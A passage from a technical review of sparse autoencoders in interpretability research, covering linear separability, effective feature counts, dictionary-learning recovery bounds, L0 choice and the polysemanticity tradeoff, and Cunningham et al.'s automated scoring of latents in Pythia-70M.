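The argument does not extend to TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest readings and set the rest to zero. A latent is active only if its reading is among the largest, so several cuts bound the region where it is active. With three directions at 120 degrees and only the largest reading kept, each latent is active in a wedge 120 degrees wide, which no single straight line can mark off. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK autoencoders can capture some features that are not linearly separable, if their angles differ. However, keeping a fixed number of latents works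 badly when some concepts take up more dimensions than others.

Researchers don't need an autoencoder to test whether real concepts are separable in a layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) fits linear classifiers to pairs of concepts, and then to each concept against all the others. The second test is stricter. In the triangle, a line can separate the centre from any one corner, but not from all three at once.

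Even when features were already separable, the autoencoder learns to separate them without labels. To train an ordinary classifier for French text, a researcher has to think of looking for French and needs labelled examples. The autoencoder needs only activation vectors, though someone still has to work out what each latent responds to.

### Higher dimension without single meanings

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why extra dimensions help linear classifiers. It counts the ways in which a flat cut can divide *N* points in *D* dimensions into two labelled classes, provided that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments:

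$$2\sum_{i=0}^{D}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

N points can be divided into two classes in 2ᴺ ways. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 divisions. If the points are the corners of a triangle and its centre, the two impossible divisions are those that put the centre in one class and all the corners in the other. In three dimensions the formula gives all 16, so lifting the centre out of the plane makes the missing two possible.

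A flat cut can produce half of all divisions when *N* = 2(*D* + 1), which is 1,026 points for 512 dimensions and 4,098 points for 2,048. This growth with dimension is a standard argument for mapping data nonlinearly into a wider space before applying a linear classifier. But the theorem counts all divisions equally, including meaningless ones. In 512 dimensions, a flat cut can produce any division of 513 points in general position, so perfectly separating a few hundred examples means little unless the classifier also works on new ones.

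The lookup table is the extreme case. If each of *N* inputs has its own latent, with value 1, the codes vary in *N* − 1 dimensions and a hyperplane can divide them in every possible way. The participation ratio is also *N* − 1, and *F* is *N*. The code scores close to the maximum on each of these measures, but a latent that responds to only one stored input does not represent any general property.

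A random expansion has a similar effect. If the rows of *M* are random directions and the biases are zero, each latent responds to about half of the features, because a random direction has a positive dot product with about half of all feature directions. The rank can still rise to *m* if the data are varied enough, because the ReLU sets each latent to zero on a different half of the activation space. The participation ratio rises much less. For activations spread evenly in every direction (a Gaussian cloud) in a wide layer, it approaches about 1.86*d*, however large *m* becomes.

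Even the code that copies each coordinate into a positive and a negative latent raises the measures, although it separates no features. For the same cloud of activations, its rank and its *F* are both 2*d*, and its participation ratio is 1.64*d*.

Neuroscientists have long been interested in high-dimensional codes, which in the brain usually come from neurons that mix meanings. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. According to the review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, recordings from monkeys performing a memory task showed that the population's activity had a higher dimension when neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures than when each responded to one condition or to a linear mixture.

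If one neuron responds to each of two yes-or-no variables, the four possible conditions form the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two conditions in which exactly one variable is true from the other two. Adding a third neuron that sums the two variables does not help, because the four points still lie in a plane. A third neuron that responds only when both variables are true moves one corner out of that plane, so a flat plane can then separate the four conditions into any two groups.

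*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* analyses an experiment with this structure, in which the direction of a reward depended on an exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder can read that direction from neurons that mix the cues nonlinearly, but not from neurons that each respond to only one cue. The paper notes that the brain may also be able to decode nonlinearly, in which case the single-cue neurons would be sufficient.

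In the example of two features on a line, "exactly one feature is active" became linearly separable in the code only because the latents did not quite match the features. The first latent is active when feature 1 occurs without feature 2, since the two features cancel when they occur together. Latents that matched the features perfectly would put the four cases at the corners of the square, where no straight line separates the cases with exactly one active feature from the other two. A latent that mixes two features can therefore make the code better for a linear classifier.

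If *n* features vary independently, a code with exactly one pure latent per feature has rank *n*. The claim about sparse autoencoders predicts that the rank rises from *d* towards *n*. A rank above *n* means that some latents respond to combinations or parts of features. A researcher who doesn't know *n* cannot tell from the rank which of these has happened.

Neuroscientists disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that it helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably, and describe it as nearly universal in several brain areas. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only a limited amount in the two cortical areas it compared. Orhan and Ma's theoretical analysis, *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015), however, finds that when several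 objects appear together, some forms of mixing severely reduce the brain's ability to decode each object, which is the same difficulty interpretability researchers have with polysemantic neurons.

Training for sparsity does not necessarily stop units from mixing features. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024), sparse autoencoders had much higher-dimensional codes than dense ones, judging by how slowly the variance fell across successive principal directions. Their units still learned similar combinations of features, which the paper interprets as mixed selectivity. These autoencoders were trained on images rather than on a network's activations, so the result shows only that high-dimensional codes and mixed selectivity can occur together.

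### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues make the most direct attempt to measure the effective dimension of a trained layer. They interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the observed features without interference, based on Shannon's theorem about compressing messages. This can't be literally true, because three independent features with activity shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give an *F* of about 1.5, but they need three dimensions to avoid overlap, however rarely two of them occur. Bereska and colleagues recommend using *F* to compare networks rather than as an absolute count.

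They first tested it on 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated a reference value from each network's weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on its activations and calculated *F* from the code. *F* and the reference value had a correlation of 0.94. The method can therefore rank small networks correctly when its assumptions hold.

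In networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained to solve three small parity problems, they varied the autoencoder's width from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, *F* levelled off as the autoencoder widened. With a penalty of 0.01, *F* kept growing, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into ever finer pieces. With a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features altogether. Without a rough idea of how many features to expect, a researcher has no independent way to choose between these settings.

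Two of their results suggest that *F* reflects a property of the network. Transformers that reverse short sequences used about 12 effective features, even when the constructed version had 45 dimensions. When the researchers compressed the networks, performance began to fall once they had fewer than *F* dimensions. The researchers suspect that superposition failed because the features in such tasks are active on most inputs.

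In networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, *F* fell by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons as a safeguard. A network can therefore have fewer effective features even when its neurons are more polysemantic.

For Pythia-70M, the paper uses existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layers of 512 coordinates. In one early MLP, about 21,000 latents were active on the sample. The paper gives *F* as 5,600 in its text and as 10,000 in a figure caption, which is about 11 or 20 times the number of coordinates. *F* was highest in the early MLPs, fell in the middle layers and rose again before the end. This resembles the pattern that other researchers found with a purely geometric measure of dimension.

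It would be circular to use these figures as evidence that the layer contained thousands of features before anyone trained an autoencoder on it, because *F* depends on the autoencoder. *F* can take any value up to *m*, and it changes with the dictionary's width, the penalty and the random starting point of training. Latents that correspond to nothing in the network's computation raise *F*, while poor reconstruction may lower it. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and advise comparing only networks analysed with identical settings.

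### Widening the network itself

An autoencoder works on features that the network has already squeezed together. A more direct remedy would be to give the network more neurons. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, to rule out extra parameters as the cause of any improvement.

Their method splits each neuron into several copies and assigns each of its input weights to exactly one copy. The copies need additional output weights, so the method deletes the smallest weights until the total returns to its original number, and then continues training. In the simplest task, the input is a list of 32 yes-or-no values divided into eight groups of four, with each group counting as one feature. The network has to report whether every value in at least one group is "yes".

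A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Doubling the number of neurons raised accuracy to 99.4% when Kong and colleagues kept the inputs of each group together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. According to their theoretical analysis, random splitting can work because two features collide only if all of their inputs end up in the same copy. For groups of four, doubling the number of neurons makes this about 128 times rarer.

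To check that interference had fallen, they calculated each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. If **w**ᵢ is the list of weights that connect feature *i* to the neurons, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2}{\sum_j (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if it is at right angles to all others, and ⅔ for each of the three directions at 120 degrees. The sum of all features' capacities cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Total capacity rose in the split networks, and larger increases went with larger gains in accuracy.

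The gains were greatest when the network had to represent many features with few neurons. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, a split network that began with 32 neurons matched an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The benefit shrank as the original network became wider, unless the number of classes also grew. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights but with copies that shared inputs generally did worse, so the additional neurons alone do not explain the improvement.

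In this intervention, the network trains again with its new neurons, so it can learn to separate features that collided before. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, receives the activations only after the features have collided. Kong and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, since a researcher could apply an autoencoder to the widened network.

Kong and colleagues' results on images also show that interference can be reduced without neurons that have recognisable meanings. Random splits did about as well as splits that tried to keep related inputs together, and the researchers infer that their grouping method probably did not find the true features. They tested only small networks, mostly classifiers with one hidden layer, and have not yet tried the method on transformers.

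## When a wider sparse code can recover the features

Premise 3 is that training a wider code to be sparse gives each feature its own coordinate, even though features do not appear in the loss. The relevant mathematics is sparse dictionary learning, which is older than language models. Working out which features are active in a vector is much easier when their directions are already known than finding those directions in the first place.

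### From image patches to activation vectors

Olshausen and Field developed sparse coding to study vision. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996), they described small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, with a penalty on active weights. The learned patterns were small, oriented edges, similar to those that many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to. Their *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set* (1997) extended the method to more patterns than a patch has pixels. Both versions used numerical optimisation to find the best weights for each patch, rather than an encoder network.

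Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) applied sparse coding to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (a piece of clothing, a drawn match, the act of fastening). They extracted about 2,000 directions from the word vectors alone, and these directions helped distinguish such senses.

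Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed the sparse autoencoder as a remedy for superposition in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They first tested it on artificial data, with 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some pairs tended to occur together. They trained autoencoders on about 15 million such vectors and compared the learned directions **f**ᵢ with the true directions **g**ⱼ, all scaled to length 1:

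$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\;\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j$$

This "mean max cosine similarity" averages the best match for each true feature, and reaches 1 when the dictionary contains every true direction. Scores were high for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3, and for dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features. However, the score is unaffected by surplus latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can match all 512 features while the other 3,584 are dead, duplicate others or correspond to nothing.

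The method was less conclusive on a language model with 31 million parameters and 256-dimensional activations. The size at which latents began to die suggested about 100,000 features, while the loss levelled off at around 32,000 latents. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gave no clear third estimate, and the team later suspected that they had trained the autoencoders too briefly.

### Reading features whose directions are known

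With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation vector, so a solver needs a reason to prefer the right one. Sparsity can provide it. Let μ be the largest overlap |**g**ᵢ·**g**ⱼ| between any two of the feature directions, again with length 1. If a vector contains *k* features and

$$k < \frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right),$$

then no other code with *k* or fewer active entries produces that vector, and standard solvers find the right code.

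To prove uniqueness, suppose that two different codes with at most *k* active entries each produced the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero. Rescale this sum so that the weight largest in magnitude is 1, and take its dot product with the direction that has this weight. That direction contributes 1. The others, of which there are at most 2*k* − 1, can cancel it only if (2*k* − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition excludes.

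For 1,024 directions in 512 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.031 by the Welch bound, so 1/μ is at most about 32 and the guarantee holds only up to *k* = 16. Random directions typically have a μ of about 0.21, and the guarantee then holds only up to *k* = 2. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, even the best arrangement has a μ of about 1/√*d*, so the guarantee covers at most about √*d*/2 active features. Covering 100 active features would require a layer with about 40,000 dimensions.

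The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that all overlaps are as large as the largest and that they all add up in the same direction. In the artificial data of Sharkey and his co-authors, μ was roughly 0.28, so the guarantee covers only two active features. The autoencoders still recovered the directions with about five features active.

Compressed sensing gives better guarantees because its condition applies to groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires that no combination of a few directions comes close to cancelling out, which random directions satisfy with high probability if the layer is wide enough. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical result that a width of order *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough to recover every combination of *k* features exactly. The solver finds the code with the smallest total absolute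 activity among all those that reproduce the vector.

Garg and his co-authors then ask how wide the code must be for a single linear map to read the features. Feature *i* is read along a direction **b**ᵢ, and every other active feature *j* adds an error of **b**ᵢ·**g**ⱼ times *j*'s value. If every overlap **b**ᵢ·**g**ⱼ is below ε/*k* and no value exceeds 1, the total error stays below ε. Random directions achieve this at a width of order *k*² log *n*/ε². For a fixed error, the number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the width, but the width has to grow with the square of the number of features active at once.

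They also prove that no other arrangement does much better:

$$d \;\ge\; \text{constant}\times\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

The proof puts all the overlaps **b**ᵢ·**g**ⱼ into an *n* × *n* table, whose rank cannot exceed *d*. A table with entries near 1 on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if *d* is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least 2*k* features interfere with the reading of one feature. At least *k* of them shift the reading in the same direction, and when those *k* are active together, the error exceeds ε.

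Increasing the number of active features from 20 to 40, out of 100,000, multiplies *k* log(*n*/*k*) by about 1.8 and the lower bound for a linear map by about 3. These figures compare only growth, because the results do not specify the constants.

### What one pass through an encoder can read

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder adds a bias and applies a ReLU, so it is not linear. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when each feature is either present or absent, because a ReLU latent that detects a feature correctly amounts to a linear classifier for it. The compressed-sensing guarantees of order *k* log(*n*/*k*) therefore do not carry over to the ReLU autoencoder.

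The bound applies to encoders that must be right for every combination of *k* features. An encoder that is allowed to fail on rare combinations could need less width. The proof does not cover TopK encoders.

With the three directions at 120 degrees, a single encoder pass can underestimate the features. When features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the encoder produces (½, ½, 0), half the true values. The error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary, because (1, 1, 0) has the smallest total of all the non-negative codes that reproduce the vector exactly. A simple iterative solver recovers this code by repeatedly subtracting the reconstruction from the input, applying the same encoder to the remainder and adding the result to the code. The first two entries become ¾, then ⅞, and approach 1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder stops after the first pass, which makes it fast enough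 to run on billions of tokens.

Separate encoder and decoder matrices recover some of the lost accuracy. To be read accurately, a feature needs a reading direction nearly at right angles to the directions along which the network stores the other features, but this reading direction does not have to match the feature's own storage direction. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all storage directions nearly coincide and linear reading still works. Low similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions therefore does not by itself indicate failure.

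### Finding the directions

If only one feature is active at a time, the activation vectors lie along *n* rays, so plotting them reveals the feature directions. With two active at a time, the vectors fill flat wedges between pairs of rays, and each feature's direction is the edge where its wedges meet. As more features become active together, the wedges gain dimensions and their edges become harder to identify from a finite sample.

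Accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify the feature directions. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) points out that an autoencoder with a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK encoder applies the same linear map, plus a constant, to all inputs with the same set of active latents. The most accurate map of this general type divides the activations into clusters and gives each cluster its own directions, so the fifth coordinate in one cluster is unrelated to the fifth coordinate in another. A sparse autoencoder gives up some of this accuracy by using one dictionary for all inputs, but without a shared dictionary a latent could not keep one meaning across inputs.

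In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also proved the width bounds, study when a shared dictionary is unique. They assume that the *n* true directions reproduce every activation vector exactly with at most *k* active features, and that no combination of 2*k* directions nearly cancels. They also assume rich data, in which every set of *k* features occurs together with freely varying values. Under these conditions, no comparable dictionary can describe the data with fewer than *k* active latents. A dictionary with fewer than *n* directions needs at least 2*k* active latents, and one with the same *n* and *k* must be the true dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. The theorem does not exclude dictionaries with more than *n* directions and *k* or more active latents, and researchers may well be using such dictionaries, since *n* is unknown.

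The assumption of rich data is essential. Suppose that two features are each either absent or present with value 1, and that the layer stores them on its two axes as *x*₁ and *x*₂. An autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder matrices could have these three latents:

$$c_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad c_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad c_3=\sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The first latent is active when feature 1 occurs alone, the second when feature 2 occurs alone, and the third when both occur. With the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the autoencoder reconstructs all four possible inputs exactly. When both features are present, the total latent activity is 1.41, whereas two latents that matched the features would have a total of 2. The loss is therefore lower for a dictionary in which no latent matches a feature, and the extra latent makes this dictionary possible.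 If the two features' values varied independently, the third latent could not represent both.

Real dictionaries may also be too small to represent all the features. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. It assumes that the dictionary may use the true number *k* of active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature. Under these assumptions, the dictionary recovers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below the *m*-th. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

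If the frequency of the *r*-th most common feature falls as 1/*r*², the number of features that the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only as √*m*. Many more were recoverable in the paper's simulations.

They used TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents to test the principle on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The median overlap was 1% for the directions of greatest variance, which principal component analysis finds.

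A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This is loose, but much closer than random directions would typically be in 3,000 or more dimensions. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toys, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these. But the comparison uses the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true features, and agreement between dictionaries could also come from a shared bias.

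### Whether training reaches them

Even if the true dictionary is the best one, training might not find it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that one training procedure recovers all the features under specific conditions on the data. In the paper's model of the data, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions with non-negative weights, and there may be more features than dimensions. The procedure adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires rarely without dying, and it uses no sparsity penalty.

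A practical version, tested on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, balanced sparsity and error well, and its latents were more consistent between training runs than those of TopK autoencoders. Consistency is weaker evidence than recovery, because two runs can learn the same wrong directions. The proof does not extend to autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty (the sum of activities in the original loss) or with TopK.

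*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a formula for the optimal solution of a standard autoencoder and shows that this solution generally fails to recover all the features, shrinking some and missing others. The unique optimum recovers every feature only when the features are extremely sparse, which is close to the case where the data lie along separate rays. The paper proposes a reweighted autoencoder as a partial remedy.

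Shi and colleagues describe related results by Tang and colleagues (2026), who treat the loss as "piecewise biconvex". Within each piece, the loss has a single valley if training adjusts only one of two groups of parameters, but can have several if it adjusts both. Tang and colleagues find that the loss need not determine a unique dictionary. They also identify ways it can produce dead latents and feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over. These results apply to a specified model and do not imply that every trained dictionary has these faults.

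A simple case of non-uniqueness arises when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Let feature 1 be the general one and feature 2 the specific one. Peng and colleagues use the fact that, for any λ ≥ 0,

$$a_1\mathbf{g}_1 + a_2\mathbf{g}_2 = (a_1+\lambda a_2)\,\mathbf{g}_1 + a_2\,(\mathbf{g}_2-\lambda\mathbf{g}_1).$$

Both sides have the same number of active terms on every input, so neither sparsity nor reconstruction can determine the direction of "dog". But both versions of each latent are active on the same inputs, and Peng and colleagues prove a form of the recovery principle that covers which inputs activate such features. A researcher who only wants to detect dogs may not mind the ambiguity, but one who adds the latent's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour would also add or subtract some of the "animal" direction.

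### Shrinkage and the choice of L0

With one active feature of value *a*, the code that minimises (*a* − *c*)² + α*c* is *c* = *a* − α/2, or zero if *a* is below α/2. The L1 penalty therefore reduces every value above α/2 by the same amount, so weaker features lose a larger share. With α = 0.1, a feature of value 0.1 loses half, and any value below 0.05 becomes zero.

Later designs avoid this by selecting the active latents separately from setting their values. Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one set of readings to select the active latents and another to set their values, and penalise only the first. JumpReLU autoencoders leave values above their threshold unchanged, penalise the number of active latents and rely on an artificial gradient in training. TopK autoencoders need no penalty, but Chen and colleagues note that TopK latents depend heavily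 on the random starting point.

All these designs still require someone to choose L0, directly or through the strength of a penalty. A wrong choice can mix features even when each value is accurate. Suppose two features at right angles each have value 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, feature 2 alone on 20%, and both on 40%. A TopK autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per input.

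If the latents match the features, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.4. If the second latent instead points halfway between the features, the autoencoder reconstructs the joint inputs perfectly. It reconstructs feature 2 alone as half of each feature, with a squared error of ½, so the average error falls to 0.1. Training therefore favours the mixed latent. Allowing two active latents would remove this advantage, because latents that match the features would then make no errors.

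In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find that autoencoders mix correlated features when L0 is too low, and that they also mix features when L0 is above the true value. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. If so, making a code sparser can make its latents less monosemantic, although researchers often treat sparsity as a sign of interpretability.

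Peng and colleagues found a similar effect with a latent that detected texts beginning with the letter "a". As the dictionary grew, the best such latent first got worse, then improved again in the largest dictionaries. It got worse because narrower latents, for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", detected some of these texts instead. The decline disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that the main cause was too low an L0.

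### Low error and single meanings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a much larger test with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its features are correlated and partly hierarchical, unlike those in many toy datasets. Even with the best possible arrangement of these directions, the coherence guarantee would cover at most 14 active features. On this benchmark, lower reconstruction error did not reliably mean better latents. In other synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders explained much of the variance but recovered few of the true directions.

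The benchmark also suggests that a stronger encoder may not solve the problem. Matching pursuit is an iterative method that selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Autoencoders with this encoder reduced the error by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. The guarantees for iterative solvers hold only when the dictionary is already correct, and during training their flexibility can produce a low error even when the dictionary is wrong.

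Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain why low error and pure latents can conflict. They call L0 the rate and the mean squared error the distortion. They define polysemanticity by comparing each latent's direction **f**ᵢ with its closest true feature:

$$P = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_j\,(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j)^2\Big)$$

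A latent that matches a feature contributes 0 to the sum, and an equal mixture of two features at right angles contributes ½. The TopK example above therefore has *P* = 0 with pure latents and *P* = ¼ with the mixed latent.

A limit on *P* cannot lower the best achievable error at a given rate, because it only removes dictionaries from consideration. To find how much the limit raises that error, Mencattini and colleagues assume that features are at right angles to each other and either present or absent, and they place some restrictions on the autoencoder. Under these assumptions, the rate and distortion of a dictionary of pure latents add up to the average number of active features.

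In the TopK example, that average is 1.4, so pure latents at a rate of 1 have a distortion of 0.4. To match the mixed dictionary's distortion of 0.1, they would need a rate of at least 1.3. They need the higher rate because both features occur in some inputs. If the features never occurred together, there would be no reason to mix them.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem's assumptions by using 20 features in six dimensions, where the directions have to overlap. They varied the number of active latents from one to eight and the strength of a penalty on *P*. Dictionaries with purer latents had a higher rate or a higher distortion, as the theory predicts. In a smaller example with four features and three latents, the dictionary started nearly monosemantic, and training rotated it towards mixtures as the error fell. Researchers who compare autoencoders only by sparsity and reconstruction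 error may therefore prefer the one whose latents are more polysemantic.

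## The experiment of Cunningham et al. (2023)

Sharkey and his co-authors had recovered known features from artificial data, but their results on a small language model were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and tested whether the latents were easier to interpret than other directions in the same layers. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024 with Robert Huben as first author, so some later work cites it as Huben et al. The results help to separate the role of the code's sparsity from that of its width, but they fall short of the abstract's conclusion that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models".

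### Models and training

Most of the experiments use the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers (numbered 0 to 5) and 512 coordinates. The main results therefore compare latents with stream coordinates rather than with true neurons. The experiments on MLP neurons are in an appendix.

The training text came from the Pile, a large public collection. For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used *R* = 2, which gives 1,024 latents, and a sparsity penalty of α = 0.00086. They trained on the data ten times over. They chose α partly by checking how many latents stayed alive at different values.

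Using one matrix for both encoding and decoding halved the autoencoder's memory use and removed the ambiguity about whether to interpret the encoder or the decoder direction. Sharing the matrix did not reduce performance on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP activations.

In a discussion of *Comparing Anthropic's dictionary learning to ours*, one of the co-authors said that separate encoder and decoder matrices could help when features overlap but never occur together. Suppose that two features have unit directions with a dot product of ½, and only the second feature is active, with value 1. A tied latent for the first feature then has the value ½ before its bias is added. With separate matrices, the latent can subtract half of the input's dot product with the second direction from its dot product with the first, which gives 0.

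### Scoring latents automatically

People cannot inspect thousands of latents by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the study of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons mentioned earlier. One language model writes a description of a latent, and another uses the description to predict when the latent will fire. The procedure has five steps:

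1. Run the model on a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, together with the activations. GPT-4 writes a short description of what makes the latent fire.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, which predicts the latent's activation on every token of ten further fragments. Five of these activate the latent strongly, and five are random fragments in which its activation varies.
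4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations over these 640 tokens. This is the autointerpretability score.
5. Skip the latent if its activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

Because of the last step, the scores cover only latents that fire reasonably often. Step 3 uses GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 because the procedure needs token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4.

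A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Suppose the description is "legal terminology" and the text is "the lawyer went to the court". The predictions might be 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the latent fires only on words for people who work in law, the true activations might be 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.73, so a description that is too broad can score well.

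Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents from layer 1 of the residual stream. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so these examples are not hand-picked.

| Latent | GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| 1 | Actions that a subject or object performs | −0.11 |
| 2 | The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
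| 3 | The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average correlation is 0.31. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so even the best of these descriptions explains only about a third of it. The description of latent 1 is worse than having none, because its predictions correlate negatively with the actual activations.

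Latent 3 has the highest score, although its description names at least two unrelated things. A latent can therefore score well without being monosemantic, as long as GPT-4 can list what the latent responds to. The score measures how well a short text describes a latent, which is related to monosemanticity but not the same as it.

Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* summarises an experiment in which Bills and colleagues adjusted directions to raise this kind of score. Those directions averaged 0.718, while the neurons in the same layer averaged 0.147. The comparison with Pythia is rough because the experiment used a different model and predictor.

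### Latents against other directions

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents in each layer of the residual stream and compared them with 150 units from each of four alternatives:

- the stream's own coordinates;
- random directions;
- the directions of greatest variance, from principal component analysis (PCA);
- the directions that independent component analysis (ICA) finds, whose values should be as statistically independent as possible.

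The latents scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. They did about as well as ICA in layer 4 and were barely better than the alternatives in the last layer.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for this decline. Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may be at fault. Later features are probably more complex and are often best described by their effect on the model's output, which this procedure does not give to GPT-4. GPT-4 is also poor at recognising patterns that depend on the previous or next token. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

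ICA was the best of the alternatives, even though it runs so slowly that it was fitted to only about 4 million activation vectors, fewer than the autoencoders. It may have done well because it looks for directions whose values are as unlike a bell curve as possible. A sparse feature has such values, since it is zero on most inputs and occasionally large, while interference is a sum of many small contributions and should roughly follow a bell curve.

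Kurtosis measures how much a distribution is dominated by rare large values. It is 3 for a bell curve and about 98 for a feature that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues found that directions with higher kurtosis tended to have higher scores, but the correlation was weak. They give it as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in a table. The correlation between scores and skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, was about 0.2.

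### Checks on the scores

Mixing strongly activating fragments with random ones can produce a misleadingly high score. Suppose that a stream coordinate alternates between 7 and 9 throughout five fragments of numerical text, and between 0 and 2 in five random fragments. If GPT-3.5 predicts 10 for every token of numerical text and 0 for all other tokens, the correlation is 0.96, even though the description gives no information about which tokens within a fragment have the higher values.

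*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that, at an earlier stage of the project, the first latents from layer 2 of the residual stream scored no higher on average than the stream's own coordinates. Some coordinates stayed high across whole fragments, and the combined score for two kinds of fragment rewarded descriptions that captured only this. When the researchers scored the two kinds separately, the latents scored higher on both. The researchers also thought they had probably not trained those first dictionaries well.

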